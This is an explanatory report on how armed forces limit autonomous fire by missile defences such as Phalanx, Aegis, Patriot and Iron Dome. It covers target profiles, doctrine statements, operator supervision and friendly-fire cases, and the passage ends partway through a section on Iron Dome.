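# Limits on the independent operation of missile defences, sentry guns and remote-controlled weapons

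## What does it mean for a weapon to operate independently?

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* says the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, then assess whether it has destroyed them, all without help from the crew. A sailor switches the gun on and chooses its settings. In automatic mode, it then fires at an incoming missile without anyone pressing a trigger.

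A weapon operates independently, or autonomously, when it selects and engages targets (applies force to them, usually by shooting) without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), trace the first automatic air defence to the Second World War, and the Phalanx naval gun went to sea in 1980. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, explains that such weapons don't need artificial intelligence, because a fixed sequence of actions tied to sensor readings is enough. Armed forces limit what these weapons may shoot at, where and for how long they may operate, and who watches them. Some of these limits are in the software, others in law, national policy or the crew's orders.

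CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen fired towards the Red Sea on 30 January 2024. The missile got within a nautical mile of the ship before a Phalanx gun hit it, according to Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* cites officials as saying that destroyers had until then stopped such missiles at eight miles or more. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers a nautical mile in about six seconds. That leaves little time for a person to read a screen, decide and press a button, which is why a navy might want a gun that can fire on its own. An outside observer cannot tell from the shoot-down alone whether a sailor approved the burst or the gun's computer released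 it.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is a chain of steps, and a machine can take over some of them while a person keeps the rest. There is no standard way to cut up the chain. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, treat aiming, the timing of the shot and even the detonation as separate tasks. Six steps are enough to describe most air defences:

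| Step | What the machine does | What a person can still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Sends out radar signals and picks up the reflections | When and where to search |
| Track | Follows the object and predicts its path | Whether the track deserves attention |
| Identify | Compares speed and path with a stored description of a target | Whether the match is right, given what else the crew knows |
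| Select | Ranks the threats, often by how soon each would hit | Which one to engage, if any |
| Engage | Aims and fires | Whether to fire or, in automatic mode, whether to stop |
| Assess | Checks whether the shot destroyed the target | Whether to fire again |

In the third row, "identify" means only that the software checks whether sensor readings match a stored pattern, called a target profile. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that this worked for large, well-defined military objects, with tanks recognised by shape and height, missiles by speed, and submarines by sound. Performance fell quickly in bad weather or against a cluttered background. The software excludes objects that don't match the profile, but it cannot determine whether a matching object is one the crew would want to hit.

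A machine can perform every step up to and including selecting a target and still leave a person to approve or refuse the shot. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, calls the critical functions. An ICRC paper for a meeting of government experts named two of them, selecting targets and attacking them (ICRC, 2016). Autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, excludes from its definition a drone that only navigates by itself and a missile that locks on to a target somebody has already chosen. This is one of several definitions, and the states that discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have not agreed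 on a common one.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and diplomats often describe the person's role in relation to a "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. With a human *in* the loop, the machine does part of the job, then waits for someone to tell it to continue. With a human *on* the loop, the machine continues by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody can intervene or, in a looser usage, nobody is watching.

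Whether a human is out of the loop does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. Scharre and Horowitz point out that a landmine and a toaster both work by a simple mechanical switch and both have the human out of the loop once they are on, so the difference between them is the task they perform.

Most air defences offer two of these arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the weapon fires at anything that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. The equipment and everything it does before firing can be the same in both modes, so changing the setting can move a weapon from one category to the other. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, has all three arrangements. Its maker, DODAAM, designed it to run the whole engagement alone, but prospective customers worried about mistakes. The company then added one mode in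 which an operator must enter a password and fire by hand, and another in which an operator supervises. DODAAM said that every user at the time of the SIPRI survey had chosen the password mode.

The labels are useful, but they don't show, among other things, how much time a person has to intervene. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a tank, count as supervised if the crew can switch them off. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from ten metres away. No crew member can veto a shot that quickly, so the crew supervises the system only in the sense of being able to shut it down.

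Human approval can also be a formality. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, describes a range of roles that a person may have. The person may deliberate about every target before any use of force, pick from a list that the machine supplies, approve a target that the machine has selected, or only hold a veto over what the machine does. The first role is plain remote control, and the last is supervision of an autonomous weapon. The two in between count as remote control only if the person really thinks about the target. If the person approves targets without thinking, the weapon is autonomous in effect, whatever its setting. This seems right, but it makes such weapons awkward to classify, because inspecting a weapon doesn't show how its operators behave.

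### Four families of weapon

*Ship defences* protect a vessel against missiles, aircraft and fast boats. Close-in guns such as the Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper defend against threats near the ship, while Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, links radar and missiles to defend against threats farther away.

*Land defences* similarly protect a base, a city or a border. The American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome launch interceptor missiles to protect a wide area. Active protection systems guard a single armoured vehicle.

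*Sentry guns* are turrets with daylight and infrared cameras that watch a border or a perimeter. Unlike the missile defences, they usually target people. Their software can detect a person from heat and movement but cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

*Remote-controlled weapons*, such as armed drones, have an operator who aims and fires from a distance through a communications link. The machine may take off, land and follow a route by itself, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person chooses the target and fires. It still raises the same questions as autonomous weapons, because operators can start approving attacks without scrutiny, and because links fail, so someone has to decide in advance what the machine will do if it loses contact with its operator.

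### How many there are

Boulanin and Verbruggen's dataset included 381 military systems with some autonomous function in April 2017, about half of them unarmed. In 154, autonomy supported targeting. Of these, 49 could engage a target without direct human involvement, and 50 were decision aids that left the final choice to a person. Another 24 were surveillance systems rather than known weapons. It was unclear from open sources whether the remaining 31 could fire by themselves, so the total that could was between 49 and 80.

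At least 89 countries owned automatic air defences, and 63 had deployed more than one type. The survey found 17 models of active protection system, seven of which were in use, and only three sentry guns, one of which had been retired. Outside the four families, it found four operational loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area and dive on a target) that could find and attack targets on their own. These were the only offensive weapons in the survey known to do so.

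The survey concentrated on the dozen or so largest arms-producing countries, left out most guided missiles and torpedoes, and relied on material such as company brochures, news reports and YouTube videos. It also recorded what weapons could do, which is weak evidence of the mode their owners kept them in. Two years earlier, Scharre and Horowitz had counted at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences. SIPRI's count of 89 was higher mostly because its map of air defences also included semi-automatic systems.

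These figures are now historical, and newer inventories have different aims. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) points to a database, Autonomous Weapons Watch, that covers weapons now in development or on sale and the companies that make them. This is a different set from the weapons that armed forces already hold. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) picks out ten examples, but its comparison of older and newer weapons is more useful here. According to the report, older weapons were mostly defensive, often stood in one place beside their operators and had fixed target profiles, while newer ones can cover more ground for longer and may have more complex or changeable profiles.

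### Three kinds of limit

The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, because something in the surroundings triggers the shot. Boulanin and colleagues sort the ways of reducing this uncertainty into three kinds.

Some limits apply to the weapon itself. Its designers and users can restrict the type of target, the area it covers, how long it stays active and how much force it can deliver. They can also build in a fail-safe that shuts it down if it malfunctions or goes outside its limits. The land version of the Phalanx, for example, engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at surface craft. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land. However, a narrow target profile is not enough on its own, because a truck carrying shells looks the same to a sensor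 as one carrying civilians.

Other limits apply to the environment. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and keep civilian ships and aircraft out, and an army can put up fences, warning signs and loudspeakers. These measures work best where one side controls the space and few civilians have reason to enter it. They are hard to apply in a town. The user must still meet the duties that the law of armed conflict imposes on anyone who attacks.

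The remaining limits govern how people and machine interact: whether someone supervises, whether that person can cancel an engagement or switch the weapon off, and whether they have the training to know when they should. Supervision requires an up-to-date picture of the situation and enough time to act on it. It can also require more people than one might expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run unmanned vehicles safely:

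N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

Here N_v is the number of vehicles, N_p is the number of payloads they carry, and the extra one is a safety officer. One robot with one payload therefore needs three people.

Boulanin and colleagues found no combination of limits that suits every case, but tightening one limit can partly make up for loosening another. The longer a weapon stays active, the narrower its range of targets and its area of operation should be. They accept that tight limits on a weapon aimed at objects, and on its surroundings, might make live supervision unnecessary in a few narrow circumstances. For weapons aimed at people, however, they expect closer human control in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Active protection systems on tanks act within milliseconds, so supervision can do almost nothing, and safety depends on the target profile and on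 who is near the tank. The United States pioneered these systems but by 2017 had never formally fielded one, and the danger to civilians and friendly troops was among its concerns.

### How armed forces use these weapons now

The ICRC's position paper describes all three kinds of limit in present practice. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers or other measures keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene.

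The account is credible and consistent with what the ICRC said about missile and rocket defences in 2016, but it is a judgement, with no figures to support "typically" or "almost all". The paper cites Scharre and Horowitz's 2015 work for its statement that operators can cancel or suspend an attack. The ICRC is also arguing for a treaty, and it presents these practices as proof that armed forces can accept restrictions, though it says the restrictions do not meet every humanitarian, ethical and legal concern. The account's strongest claim, "almost all", is about supervision, which is the least effective of the limits when a shot takes milliseconds.

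Mines are the major exception. The ICRC regards them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and armies have used them with far fewer restrictions, causing enough harm that states wrote treaties against them. The ICRC also sees the present limits loosening as armed forces bring artificial intelligence into targeting, develop swarms and widen the range of targets and situations. A loitering munition that searches a wide area for vehicles to attack is not subject to several of these limits. It is not fixed in place, its targets may resemble civilian traffic, and the ground beneath it is not fenced off.

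## How is automatic fire limited in ship defences?

Ships need to shoot quickly because a missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until it is close. The problem became urgent on 21 October 1967, when Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made Styx missiles. According to a 2009 article by a former American sailor on NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, fleets had until then prepared to shoot down piloted aircraft and had little that could hit a small missile flying low. The Phalanx was one of the weapons introduced in response.

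The distance at which a ship's radar can first see a missile depends on how high each of them is above the water. With heights in metres and the distance in kilometres, the usual approximation is

d ≈ 4.12 × (√h_radar + √h_missile)

where the constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the earth. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 27.6 km. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, covers that in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second covers it in 31. These are the best cases, since waves and jamming can delay detection. Much of the time has gone before the gun can be of any use, as the distances that NavWeaps gives for the Phalanx show (taking its miles as nautical miles):

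| Event | Distance to ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missile clears the horizon | 27.6 km | 92 s | 31 s |
| Search radar picks it up | 18.5 km | 62 s | 21 s |
| Fire-control radar locks on | 9.3 km | 31 s | 10 s |
| Gun opens fire | 3.7 km | 12 s | 4 s |
| Missile comes within effective range | 1.5 km | 5 s | under 2 s |

A sailor could approve a shot at a single slow missile if the crew is alert and the radar detects the missile on time, because about 19 seconds pass between lock-on and the first round. With the faster missile, the crew has six seconds. Once a missile is within 1.5 km, bullets take more than a second to reach it, and it is too late for a human decision to be useful. The case for automatic fire based on lack of time is therefore strong for supersonic missiles and any missile the radar detects late, but weaker for the rest.

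The number of incoming missiles matters as well as their speed. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan said at the *Maritime Security Dialogue*, an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, that Aegis was developed to counter large raids of cruise missiles from Soviet warships and bombers. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives large raids as the reason for automatic modes in air defences generally, because they would overwhelm the operators. If ten missiles clear the horizon together, the crew has the same 92 seconds to deal with all of them.

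### The Phalanx, from search to ceasefire

Boulanin and Verbruggen found that in all air defences a commander decides whether to activate the weapon. Once switched on, the Phalanx, a close-in gun, fires by itself only if it is in automatic mode with ammunition fed to the gun. In manual mode the computer still finds the threat and recommends firing, but a sailor has to fire. In standby the gun does not engage, and the Phalanx on the frigate USS Stark was in standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship in 1987. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns probably run in automatic mode as standard, because they are the last line of defence.

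Once the gun is on, its search radar turns 90 times a minute, so it looks in each direction every two-thirds of a second. The software starts a track on anything it picks up and applies three tests, which NavWeaps sets out:

- The object must be getting closer. The software discards anything outbound.
- Its heading and speed must allow it to hit the ship.
- Its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can change.

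Boulanin and Verbruggen list much the same tests, but their source is the NavWeaps article, so their list doesn't independently confirm it. Neither source gives the speeds.

An aircraft that flies towards the ship at the right speed passes all three tests. The Phalanx does not read identification friend or foe (IFF) signals, the radio replies that identify an aircraft as friendly. Reading them would only partly solve the problem, because IFF cannot confirm that an aircraft is hostile. An aircraft that sends no reply may have a broken transponder.

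According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, operators of air defences generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system during operations and use them to mark out zones where it is safe to engage. This protects aircraft that keep to their expected routes, but does less for a helicopter or private aircraft with no fixed route.

The gun's short range probably protects bystanders more than any other limit. The standard naval round has a maximum effective range of about 1,490 metres and travels about 5,500 metres at most, so it cannot hit an airliner cruising at 10,000 metres. However, a round is still dangerous beyond its effective range. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy chaff and hit the battleship USS Missouri about five kilometres away. Mechanical and software stops also prevent the gun from firing into certain sectors, but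 their purpose is to keep it from hitting its own ship.

When the target is in range, the gun opens fire at up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The fire-control radar tracks both the incoming missile and the outgoing bullets, and the computer adjusts the aim until the two meet, a method NavWeaps calls closed-loop spotting. The gun presumably starts firing well beyond its effective range so that the computer can use the first rounds to correct the aim. This correction only improves the aim at a target the software has already accepted, so it doesn't protect against choosing the wrong target.

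The gun ceases fire when the target disappears from the radar, or when it abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. The computer then moves to the next threat and can process up to six at a time. The operator can end the engagement sooner by using a manual override to hold fire or drop a target. In the example above, the operator has the same 19 seconds, or six, to do this before the gun fires. The override also depends on someone noticing the mistake, and human control can itself fail. The Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri was in manual control when it shot down an American aircraft in 1996.

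The last limit is ammunition. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 21 seconds at the highest rate of fire, after which sailors have to reload. This limits the damage a malfunctioning gun can do, although navies that buy the gun would presumably prefer it to carry more rounds.

The Dutch Goalkeeper has a heavier 30-millimetre gun but works in much the same way as the Phalanx. It has its own search and tracking radars, and once the crew has set it to automatic, it can detect and fire on a target without further orders. Its short range and concentration on incoming missiles limit it much as they limit the Phalanx. A closer comparison would need to cover each navy's rules for switching its gun to automatic, but Boulanin and Verbruggen found too little public information on such rules to compare systems in detail.

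### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the U.S. Navy, that the makers of the Phalanx designed it as a stand-alone defence and that it entered service before Aegis was fully operational. Aegis runs the ship's main radar, which can follow more than 100 objects, and controls missiles that reach far beyond the range of any gun. The Phalanx's short range helps protect airliners from it, but Aegis needs other limits because its missiles reach much farther.

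The most important of them is the *doctrine statement*, an if-then rule that the crew enters into the system's computer. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a paper by a U.S. Navy commander at the Naval War College, describes what such a rule can refer to:

- the position of the track, including its range, bearing and altitude
- its movement, including its course, its speed and how close it will come to the ship
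- its identity, if the crew or the system has assigned one
- its response to an IFF signal
- whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

The contents of real statements are secret, but under an invented one, the system would engage any object that is in the air, comes from the north-east, flies below 100 metres at more than 250 metres a second, will pass within a kilometre of the ship and gives no friendly reply. It would not engage an airliner at medium altitude, which is too high, or a friendly jet with a working transponder, which would reply. Each added condition excludes some innocent objects but may also exclude a missile that behaves in a way the crew did not expect.

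When a track meets the conditions, Aegis's response depends on its setting. Public descriptions agree that the settings range from manual to automatic, but give little detail about the exact modes. If the crew must approve firing, Aegis stops after working out how to hit the track. In automatic mode, it can also choose a weapon and launch it. Turning off a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch disables the vertical missile launchers, so no doctrine statement can fire a missile from them. Montgomery describes the switch as acting on the missile launchers, and the Phalanx has its own control panels.

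According to Montgomery, the U.S. Navy in practice requires a human decision before each Aegis engagement, both in the doctrine statements and through the switch. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The two accounts are compatible if Montgomery is describing the normal setting and Boulanin and Verbruggen an exception for emergencies. But Boulanin and Verbruggen rely on a 2005 conference paper about simulation models, which is weak evidence of what crews do at sea. Work adds that Aegis can return to human control quickly, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

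Doctrine statements move human judgement to an earlier point. Before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to meet in the region, and the operators use these to write the statements, choosing values such as the 100 metres and the 250 metres a second. They should revise the statements when the ship moves to another region. A captain who allows automatic engagement under a statement has made a decision about every object that will meet its conditions.

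Deciding in advance, through a doctrine statement, what the system may engage is different from approving a shot at a particular object. The captain has more time to think and can take advice, but knows less, because the object has not appeared yet. A mistake in the statement also applies to every object that matches it. The decision is therefore only as good as the captain's ability to predict what the system will do. People Montgomery interviewed who had run Aegis systems did not trust it enough to let it fire while they only supervised, partly because operators did not understand how the doctrine statements interact, and partly because radar sometimes shows objects that aren't there or misses ones that are. If a captain cannot tell how a dozen statements will combine, it is hard to say that he or she has decided in advance what the ship may engage.

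Montgomery nevertheless wants the Navy to become more willing to use automation. Her paper opens with a fictional destroyer near a Chinese-held reef, whose captain requires human permission for any engagement. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, supersonic missiles are less than five seconds away, and the ship is lost. She argues that policy-makers who insist on human judgement have overestimated how much time people would have and how reliably they would use it. She proposes making the machine's behaviour more predictable and traceable, so that crews have reason to trust it.

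Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, draw nearly the opposite lesson. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four that had been involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings have not secured real human control, because operators now watch the system rather than control it and must make very difficult judgements at the last moment. They want the law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the situation, and can question the system's output.

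Neither Montgomery nor Bode and Watts have shown how often the problem occurs. Montgomery's destroyer is hypothetical, and Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong. Yet they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The operators Montgomery interviewed would not meet the first of Bode and Watts's conditions, and her proposals for predictable and traceable machines would help to meet it. They disagree about what a navy should do in the meantime when a supersonic missile is approaching.

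### Is the open sea a sufficient safeguard?

A common defence of automatic fire at sea is that there is hardly anyone else to hit, which is largely right in mid-ocean but does not necessarily hold in the other places where warships often have to fight. In mid-ocean, very little else looks like a missile flying a few metres above the water towards a warship, there are no houses underneath, and a gun with a range of a kilometre or two is unlikely to hit a bystander.

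The Strait of Hormuz is about 39 km wide at its narrowest, so a missile launched from the nearest shore at a ship in the middle has less than 20 km to fly. That takes about 65 seconds at 300 metres a second and 22 seconds at 900, which gives the crew less time than the radar horizon would in open water. Automatic fire is therefore more useful in the strait, but it is also more dangerous because the strait normally carries about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil trade (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz*). A navy cannot easily keep other states' ships out, because they have a right to pass through.

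War reduces this traffic. Schuler reported in May 2026 that missiles, drones, mines and insurance costs had largely paralysed commercial shipping in the strait. Some merchant ships were still there, however. The United States had just brought out two that were stranded, before pausing the effort within 48 hours of starting it, and a French shipping company confirmed an attack on one of its vessels that same week.

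Small boats are particularly difficult because a fast attack boat and a fishing boat can both approach a warship in a strait, and neither speed nor heading is enough to tell them apart. The U.S. Navy gave the current Phalanx an electro-optical sensor, a stabilised camera system, to help it deal with small craft, helicopters and drones. The Navy describes the gun as automatically engaging anti-ship missiles and high-speed aircraft, but its fact sheet does not specify whether the gun may fire at boats without a sailor's approval. Time pressure gives little reason to allow this, since a boat doing 40 knots needs about four minutes to cover five kilometres.

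Aircraft raise the same problem at longer range. In 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near a commercial airway after the cruiser's crew misread correct data from the system. The crew made the decision to fire, so the incident is not evidence against automatic mode itself, but it shows that a ship at sea can still have civilians in its line of fire.

Slow drones also make a target profile less reliable for identifying threats. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), a surface warfare officer says he can recognise a missile by its origin and speed, while drones behave like aeroplanes. If a crew lowers a gun's minimum target speed so that it will engage a propeller-driven drone, helicopters and light aircraft may also meet the new limit. Crews usually have more time to respond to a drone, however.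 One flying at 50 metres a second takes about nine minutes to cover 27.6 km, which is long enough for a person to look at it unless there are a great many.

The open sea is best seen as one of several limits on automatic fire, and a ship loses it as it approaches a coast. The ship can compensate by narrowing its doctrine statements, marking out safe corridors for aircraft or returning to human approval. Waiting for human approval is riskiest in a strait, where missiles arrive soonest.

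### The Red Sea and the Gulf since 2024

The fighting with the Houthis and later with Iran has tested these defences more than anything in the preceding decades. Bradley Martin, a retired officer, told Ziezulewicz that American ships had carried out far more engagements in about a year than the Navy had in the previous fifty, and had mostly handled them correctly. Later, on 7 May 2026, Iranian missiles, drones and small boats attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz but hit none of them, according to U.S. Central Command. The destroyer USS Spruance shot down twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during a deployment that included combat against Iran from February to August 2026 (Bahtic, 2026, *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East*).

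These reports list what the ships destroyed but not the mode in which they fired, so a successful interception does not by itself show that a ship fired automatically. Even in the best-known case, the Phalanx shot from USS Gravely in January 2024, the official who confirmed it to Navy Times would not explain why the ship had used the gun instead of one of its longer-range weapons.

The available public record points mostly to people approving missile launches at a distance. Ziezulewicz describes 10 to 20 sailors on watch under a tactical action officer in a ship's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. They flag incoming missiles and approve orders to fire. Task & Purpose reported that the crew of the destroyer USS Carney had seconds to detect a missile and decide how to engage it. A decision made that quickly may be little more than a check that the system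 is right, but automatic mode would leave out that check.

The Phalanx seems to have played a small part, as Osborn judged in *Ocean Warrior Defenses*, a commentary from May 2026, that few threats had got through the outer defences to the closest weapons. The gun was also unsuited to much of the work. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, pointed out in RUSI's *How US warships are shooting down Houthi drones in the Red Sea* (2023) that ships rely mainly on missiles to defend a wide area, and that a Phalanx cannot protect a merchant ship miles away. The Phalanx, which has the tightest physical limits, can therefore protect only the ship that carries it. To protect other ships, the Navy has to fire missiles across airspace that it shares with its own aircraft, and in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 there.

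Officers told Ziezulewicz that identification had become difficult. A former destroyer captain said that the system or its operators could swap the tracks of a drone and a friendly jet when the two were at a similar bearing and range. Crews trained to select a doubtful track, examine it and query it again. He said this was hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with fifteen aircraft plus missiles and drones. Ships also had to agree on what each track was, and one participant could impose an identity on a shared track through the data link even if another disagreed. An IFF or identity condition in a doctrine statement therefore works only if the track is labelled correctly.

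The crews adapted the settings as they went. The captain of USS Carney said that technicians ashore had helped the ship adapt its use of Aegis (Fabey, *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations*), so people far from the ship can also influence an engagement before it begins. The former destroyer captain described one such adjustment. Sand and heat in the Red Sea produced false tracks that seemed to approach the ship at 780 knots, about 400 metres a second, and then vanished. To remove them, a crew has to tune the radar's filters to the exact place and weather. He worried that sailors who got used to dismissing such tracks would one day dismiss a missile.

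## How is automatic fire limited in land-based missile and rocket defences?

Land-based missile batteries usually defend airspace that friendly aircraft use and people live under. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The incident shows that air defences can misidentify friendly aircraft when enemy aircraft are in the same airspace, but it is not evidence against automatic fire in particular, because the announcement did not name the weapon or its mode.

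Debris is the other difference. At sea, the remains of a missile and its interceptor mostly fall into the water. Over a city they fall on streets and roofs, even when the crew has chosen the right target and hit it. Holding fire can also kill people, because a rocket that gets through may hit a house. The main land systems handle these dangers differently:

| System | Usual target | Mode | Area defended | Supervision | Main danger to bystanders |
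| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot | Ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, aircraft | Semi-automatic or automatic | A city or large base | A crew, under a headquarters that may reserve the decision to fire | Friendly or civilian aircraft classified as missiles |
| Iron Dome | Rockets and artillery shells | Operator approves a firing plan; automatic mode also available | 100 to 150 square km per battery | A small crew with 15 seconds or less | Debris, friendly aircraft |
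| Land Phalanx | Rockets, artillery and mortar shells | Automatic, or with a person releasing fire | A kilometre or two around the gun | Operators at the base | Falling rounds, helicopters near the base |
| Active protection | Anti-tank missiles and rockets | Automatic | One vehicle | Crew can switch it off but cannot approve shots | Soldiers and civilians beside the vehicle |
| Counter-drone vehicles | Drones | Automated tracking; approval rules vary or are secret | A few kilometres | Operators in or near the vehicle | Friendly drones, light aircraft, stray rounds |

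### Patriot's two modes

Patriot can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the rules behind the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s.

Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and a government would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets also fly. Hawley's main complaint is that once a crew selects Patriot's automatic mode, there are few points at which an operator can influence the computer's choices short of stopping an engagement. He also calls the rules brittle, meaning they cope badly with unusual or ambiguous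 cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode at all.

Upgrades from 1988 onwards gave Patriot a limited ability to shoot down ballistic missiles, a process too fast and complicated for a person to take part in each step. So crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley thinks the apparent success led the Army to trust it too much.

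One compromise is to allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles but require human approval to fire on aircraft. However, this protects an aircraft only if the computer doesn't classify it as a missile.

### How Patriot classifies a track

Patriot's software classifies a track by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an IFF signal. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions, were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide. In 2003 a British jet descending towards its base met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Like rewriting an Aegis doctrine statement for each region, this would carry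 the risk of missing an unexpected missile.

An IFF reply keeps an aircraft from being classified as an anti-radiation missile, but only if the transponder works and the battery has loaded the right codes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the 2003 Iraq war and in many earlier exercises.

Even an accurate classifier produces many false alarms when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days, against nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles but wrongly labelled one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. The share of its missile labels that belonged to friendly aircraft would be

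(41,000 × 0.0001) / (41,000 × 0.0001 + 9) = 4.1 / 13.1 ≈ 31%

An error rate that looked excellent in testing would therefore make almost a third of the alarms false. There were actually far more chances for error, because about 60 Patriot units were in the field and one flight could pass several of them. The Board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

It concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation was suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to this war. It called for more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. These corridors work only if planners know where the batteries are and which way they can fire.

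### Who decides that a Patriot may fire

Besides refusing or halting an engagement, the crew can abort a missile in flight, which is impossible with a bullet.

Commanders can also leave the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system then tracks and classifies as usual but cannot launch, so someone can check the target again. But returning a launcher to "ready" lets the computer fire at once. Hawley reports that in 2003 an officer gave that order intending only to prepare, and a Patriot destroyed an American F/A-18.

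The decision can also belong to a higher headquarters. After that incident, the Air Force, which has operational control of American Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Hawley points out that there is often no time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat.

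Approval from senior commanders is more practical against slower targets. In Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers*, an Israeli officer describes firing a Patriot at a drone from Gaza in 2014, after radioing as far up as the air force commander and receiving permission. He says such decisions take 10 to 45 seconds. A colleague who launched an Arrow, a longer-range interceptor, at a missile from Syria in 2017 says he had no time to consult anyone. This division makes sense because slow targets also most resemble friendly aircraft.

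None of these limits helps much if the crew assumes the computer is right. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's efforts to fit the system to its users, defines effective control as soldiers making the final firing decision rather than uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation. Tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but this information did not reach the training courses, which taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. In his later paper, Hawley says that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

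Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992 and has an interest in being proved right, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews were taught to trust the system. The Army has since taught operators to question a classification, but as of 2017 the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Iron Dome and the rockets it ignores

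Iron Dome has an easier prediction problem, since most of its targets are unguided rockets. Once the motor burns out, gravity and the air determine the rest of the flight. The radar follows the first part of the path, and the computer works out where it will end. Without air resistance, a rocket that starts at speed v and angle θ would land at a distance of

R = v² × sin(2θ) / g

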